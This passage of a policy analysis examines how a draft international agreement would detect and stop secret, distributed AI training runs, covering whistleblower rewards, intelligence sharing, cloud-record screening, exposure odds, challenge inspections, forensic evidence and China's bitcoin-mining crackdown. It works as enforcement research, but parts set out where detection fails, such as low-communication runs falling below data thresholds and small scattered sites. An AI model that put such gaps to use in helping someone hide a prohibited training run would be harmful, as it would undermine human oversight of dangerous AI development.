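Rahman thinks whistleblowing suits this problem because installing and maintaining a scattered network takes more people than a single data centre does, and any of them might report it. Meta's rate of hardware failures gives a rough idea of the maintenance needed. At that rate, the two-site network would have a failure about every two months, which one technician could handle. The 34-site network would have one every four days, and Rahman's largest network, spread over 4,706 sites, would have one every 40 minutes. Whistleblowing is therefore much more promising against a large network than against the smallest illegal one.

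Financial rewards can make people more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and Rahman reports that its programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same share to whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean.com, officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The Act would also bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports.

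The bill is not yet law. A House committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). As of early December, no outlet appears to have reported a vote by the full House. The bill is not among the three chip measures that Eastland says leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. It will lapse if the House doesn't act before a new Congress begins in January 2027.

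Even if it passes, the bill would cover exports but not training, so an engineer who discovered a secret network of lawfully bought chips in Texas would have nothing to report under it. Rahman recommends a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. Paying informants a share of the fine might be a poor incentive in small cases. If the fine equalled the cost of the hardware, an informant would get between $160,000 and $480,000 for exposing the two-site network, and up to $9 million for the 34-site one. A fixed minimum reward would strengthen the incentive to report small networks, which are the hardest to detect.

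Article X of MIRI's draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and their families from dismissal, harassment and prosecution, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from speaking, and require member states to offer them asylum. The article doesn't promise a reward. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could add one, but warn that some people would see this as paying citizens to betray their own country.

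Two parts of the article need more work. It forbids criminal action in retaliation for a report but doesn't specify whether a government could still prosecute informants for their own part in the run. Most people who know about a secret network will have helped to build it, so they would want a clear answer before reporting it. The article also requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The Chinese government might therefore learn the identity of a Chinese engineer who reported one of its projects. The drafters should state that protecting identities takes priority.

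### Intelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on states, rather than an international spy agency, to gather intelligence through their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and to pass what they learn to the technical body. Member states would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide activity from them. The drafters borrowed this promise from Cold War missile treaties.

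This division of labour has precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned about undeclared nuclear work in Iran partly from other governments' intelligence, and that such intelligence also led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. But the IAEA could not force North Korea to let inspectors in. North Korea refused the inspection in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

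The rule on unfiltered sharing is also a problem here, because intelligence agencies normally share secrets on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on without permission. If the United States had a source inside a Chinese network and told the technical body, the information would go straight to Beijing. The two states with the best intelligence services would probably keep their most valuable leads about each other to themselves, so the technical body would learn mostly about private groups and smaller countries.

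### Cloud providers' records

An evader might rent chips from several cloud companies instead of buying them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to catch this, mostly using data that these companies already collect. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that they verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.

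In the method's first step, a provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and a job below all three is not training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24, so that the system also detects pieces of a larger run.

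The regulator then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, since each might have continued training the same model. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combines both kinds. If the total operations or the overall speed exceeds the limit for a single run, an inspector examines the jobs more closely. Because the method counts operations, splitting a run into shorter jobs doesn't help the evader. Seferis and Fist also argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computing that training requires.

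They argued for their conclusion but did not test the method on real records. They identified one case in which it would fail, when parallel jobs exchange almost no data. They thought this unlikely because the experiments they knew of used small models and reduced communication about 500-fold, which would still leave a large and regular flow of data for a frontier model.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, has since weakened that argument. Its training run compressed updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps, so it exchanged about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training would. Seferis and Fist recommend setting the data threshold "few orders of magnitude" below what ordinary training would exchange. A threshold 1,000 times lower would miss a run like Covenant-72B, while one 10,000 times lower would catch it but would also flag more law-abiding customers.

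False alarms would be a bigger problem under the draft agreement than in monitoring frontier training. If regulators kept the same hundredfold margin below the draft's ban at 10^24 operations, they would flag every job above 10^22. An H100 can do about three jobs of that size a year, so a provider with 10,000 of them might have to report 30,000 jobs a year. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but more than a few can afford training at 10^24.

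The evader in Rahman's simulation owns all the chips, so no cloud provider has records of the run. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would also monitor the big providers' clusters directly. The method would still be useful for connecting jobs in different registered facilities, particularly jobs below 10^22 FLOP, which don't need approval. It could be more useful before any agreement exists, because most of what it needs is already in place.

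### How the chance of exposure grows

All these sources of information work better against networks with more sites. A simple calculation illustrates by how much. The 1% in it is an arbitrary figure, because nobody has measured how often a hidden site would come to light, and neither Rahman nor MIRI has published this sum. If each site has a probability p of exposure per year, independently of the others, then a network of n sites that operates for T years has a probability of

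P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × T)

that at least one site is exposed. With p at 1%, the results are:

| Illegal activity | Sites | Duration | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training beyond 10^23 FLOP | 1 | 73 days | 0.2% |
| Training to 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 2 years | 4% |
| Training to 10^24 FLOP, faster | 9 | 6 months | 4% |
| Training to 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 2 years | 50% |
| The same, with a model as good as before the memory limit | 170 | 2 years | 97% |

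The last row applies Rahman's estimate that the memory limit would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. In this illustration, the limit raises the chance of getting caught from 50% to near certainty.

The draft's lowest thresholds are the hardest to enforce. The authorities would need to find 16% of hidden sites each year, instead of 1%, to have an even chance of discovering the two-site run within two years. An agreement with a training limit of 10^25 FLOP would be much easier to enforce than one with a limit of 10^24, although it would permit more dangerous models. Training faster wouldn't reduce the evader's risk, because it would require proportionally more sites.

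However, the sites are probably not independent. The same people choose, equip and run all of them, so how careful the organiser is affects the risk at every site. Suppose half of all evaders are careful, with a yearly risk of 0.1% per site, and the other half have a risk of 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposing a 34-site network falls from 50% to 40%, and for 170 sites it falls from 97% to 64%. The surviving networks would tend to belong to the most capable organisers, whom a regulator should worry about most.

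Shared staff and suppliers can also make an evader easier to catch. One disgruntled accountant could reveal every site at once, even in a network of two. The 4% figure could therefore be too low, though exposing one site would not necessarily lead investigators to the others.

### Challenge inspections

If the host government cooperates, the local police can get a warrant to enter a suspected site, so investigators don't need the treaty to get in. Challenge inspections matter when other states suspect that a government is protecting a network or running one itself.

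Under Article X, a member state would ask the Executive Council for an inspection and present its evidence. If the Council approved by consensus, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

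The requirement for consensus is the most serious weakness. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and nothing in the article stops a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so either could block an inspection of itself. Rahman's "medium" rating for challenge inspections against states seems too generous for the two states most able to run a secret programme.

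The 24-hour deadline suits a large data centre, which nobody can empty in a day, but two servers could be removed in that time. Searching departing vehicles would help only if officials were already nearby, and in a large country they often wouldn't be.

The quota is also small compared with the networks in Rahman's simulation. If all the sites were in one country and each inspection covered one of them, inspecting 34 sites would take up 20 months of the quota, and inspecting 170 would take up eight and a half years. Rahman recommends searching all suspected sites at the same time. The draft doesn't say whether a search of ten connected sites would count as one inspection or ten, so the drafters should specify that it counts as one.

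Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent for challenge inspections. Rahman repeats another paper's claim that these took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, but 18 was the most that the New START treaty allowed each side per year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. They were also visits to declared bases, so they are closer to the draft's routine checks on registered clusters than to a search for a hidden site. But New START did give each side the right to inspect without asking a council that included the other.

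Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows any member to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it within 12 hours, whereas the draft agreement requires every member of its own Council to approve an inspection.

Even with the stronger rule, no government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors have instead made thousands of routine visits to declared sites. Governments may have feared a diplomatic crisis, retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The procedure may still have deterred some cheating, but it has no record of success that an AI agreement could rely on.

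A better draft might let the United States and China each inspect the other a fixed number of times a year without a vote, and use the convention's rule for everyone else. Either government could still turn inspectors away, but doing so would openly break the agreement, and the refusal would be useful evidence.

The present draft gives the United States more freedom to attack a suspicious Chinese site than to inspect it, and gives China the same freedom towards American sites. Article XI lets the Council order a violator to give up its hardware, but the violator could block that order if it also needs consensus. Article XII lets any member state take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, without a prior vote when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The state should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and the Council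 reviews the action afterwards.

### Proving what a site was doing

Rahman warns that a regulator who finds a site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network. The chips are legal to own, and on their own they couldn't do enough training within two years to break the draft's ban, so prosecutors would need evidence that they were used together with chips at other sites.

Training leaves traces on a machine that ordinary use of a model doesn't, such as AdamW's running averages. Low-communication methods leave further traces, such as DiLoCo's outer momentum or SparseLoCo's store of unsent changes. Finding these would suggest that the machine had been training alongside others, though a researcher might also use DiLoCo legally on a single node.

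The amount of training is stronger evidence. By the end of the run, each site in Rahman's two-site network holds a 91-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.9 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that training takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as the site's own chips could have performed. Somebody else must have done the rest, unless the owner started from a published model, which inspectors could check by comparing the parameters.

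Finding a second site would make the case much easier to prove. Replicas in DiLoCo start every round from the same parameters, so two sites in the same network would hold nearly identical copies of an unpublished model, which could not be a coincidence. If the network instead split its model across sites, each site would hold only some of the layers, and its owner would have trouble explaining the purpose of having part of an unknown language model.

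Inspectors should also check that the logs are genuine. For registered clusters, Article VII allows inspectors to rerun declared work and compare the results. They could do the same with a seized machine by starting from a saved version of the model, repeating the recorded steps, and checking whether the result matches the next saved version. Small numerical differences between runs would be normal, so the match would not need to be exact.

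All of this assumes that inspectors can read the data on the machine. If they can't, the case would depend on purchase records, payments between sites, and testimony. A government could make such cases easier to prove by requiring anyone with more than a few data-centre chips to keep a basic record of how they use them, and by penalising owners who don't. This would burden small laboratories, so it would be fairer to punish missing records with only a fine and the loss of the chips, and to require full proof of an illegal run before sending anyone to prison.

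### Stopping the rest of the network

Seizing one site may not stop a run. Rahman points out that networks using methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training after losing individual nodes. A 34-site network that lost one site would still have 97% of its chips. If it lost half its sites midway through a two-year run, the rest could still finish, but in another two years instead of one. Because every replica contains the whole model, any surviving site would have a complete copy of the partly trained model.

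Late discovery is therefore much less valuable than early discovery. By Charles and colleagues' fitted formula, a well-proportioned model trained with half the computing has a loss only about 3.5% higher. If the authorities stopped a run at its midpoint but missed one copy of the model, someone could still have a dangerous model. In the 1% illustration, the chance of discovering the 34-site network in the first half of its run is 29%.

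Investigators who find one site but don't know where the others are should usually wait, then search every site at the same time. A month of quiet surveillance would let a two-year run do about 4% more of its training, which improves the model very little. In that time, investigators might identify a technician who visits other addresses or a company that pays several electricity bills, and so find the other sites. An immediate raid makes more sense if the run is nearly finished or the owner seems about to move the model.

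Coordination can be a weak point for an illegal network. If a central synchroniser combines the updates, seizing it would halt the run until somebody replaced it. The open networks so far have also depended on companies such as Pluralis and Cloudflare, which a court could order to stop supporting them. If a network pays its participants in cryptocurrency, regulators could also put pressure on the exchanges that list its token, since many participants would leave if they couldn't sell it.

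A fully decentralised network would leave only the participants to hold responsible. Under the draft's broad definition of a cluster, someone who contributes one gaming card to a large run could technically be part of an illegal cluster. It would be unjust to treat the 330 people who contributed to a run like Pluralis-8B as if each had organised it. Most would not know the run's total FLOP, and some might not know that any limit existed.

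A fairer law would punish organisers from the start but give volunteers a warning first. The authorities could publish a notice that a network was illegal and penalise only volunteers who stayed in it after a deadline. Landlords, data centres and storage companies could have similar protection if they acted promptly once an official told them about an illegal customer. American copyright law already treats websites this way when users upload pirated material. Warnings would work well for companies that want to obey the law, but less well for participants who joined because they oppose any control of AI.

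Stopping a network that spans several countries would require their governments to act at once. If one country searched its sites on Monday and another waited until Friday for court approval, the second group of sites would have four days' warning. Ordinary requests for legal help between countries can take months, so member states would need to agree in advance which judge or official could approve an urgent search, and to rehearse the procedure. The searches would not exhaust the inspection quota, since 34 sites spread across 17 countries would need only two inspections in each.

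Countries outside the agreement would have no duty to let inspectors in. The draft proposes pressuring them, starting with sanctions and visa bans and ending with force. The threat of force might be credible against a large data centre, but a military strike on two servers in an office block would be hard to reconcile with the draft's own rule that protective actions must be proportionate. A cyberattack would do less harm to bystanders, but the attacker would have to know where the servers were and be able to reach them.

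### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China has already tried to shut down a large amount of dispersed computing. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to compete for new coins, which they earn by adding entries to the currency's public ledger. In the spring of 2021, over 40% of the world's mining took place in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The government ordered a crackdown that May, and local authorities closed mines across the country over the following weeks.

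After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Cambridge's figures put its share of global mining at zero in July and August. In September the share was back at about 22%, second only to the United States, and it was still about 21% in January 2022. Cambridge's researchers thought it unlikely that so many machines had restarted within a month. They suspected that some miners had carried on secretly throughout the summer and stopped hiding their location once they felt safer.

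These figures are estimates based on data from mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) that represented only part of the world's mining. They also rely on internet addresses to locate miners, and those locations can be wrong. But if the figures are roughly right, one of the world's most powerful governments cut mining on its territory by about half and failed to eliminate the rest, even though mines use a great deal of electricity.

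In some ways, secret training would be harder to sustain than secret mining. A miner's machines work separately and earn money every day, so a miner who loses half of them keeps about half the income. A training network earns nothing until it has a useful model, and its sites have to keep exchanging updates. Its owner would also need chips that come from a few closely watched factories. But the two-site network uses only about 40 kilowatts, far less than a commercial mine, and would have to stay hidden for only two years.

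A ban on training networks would also have to be enforced more completely than China's ban on mining. China could tolerate some illegal mining, because each mine that closed saved electricity and reduced financial risk. An agreement to prevent dangerous AI could fail if the authorities missed a single network.

Much of the mining moved abroad as miners shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. The Bitcoin network's total computing power had fallen by about half, but it recovered by the end of 2021. The draft agreement's rules on selling and moving chips are meant to prevent such moves, but they would not cover a small unregistered site whose owner took 16 chips to another country before the authorities knew about them.
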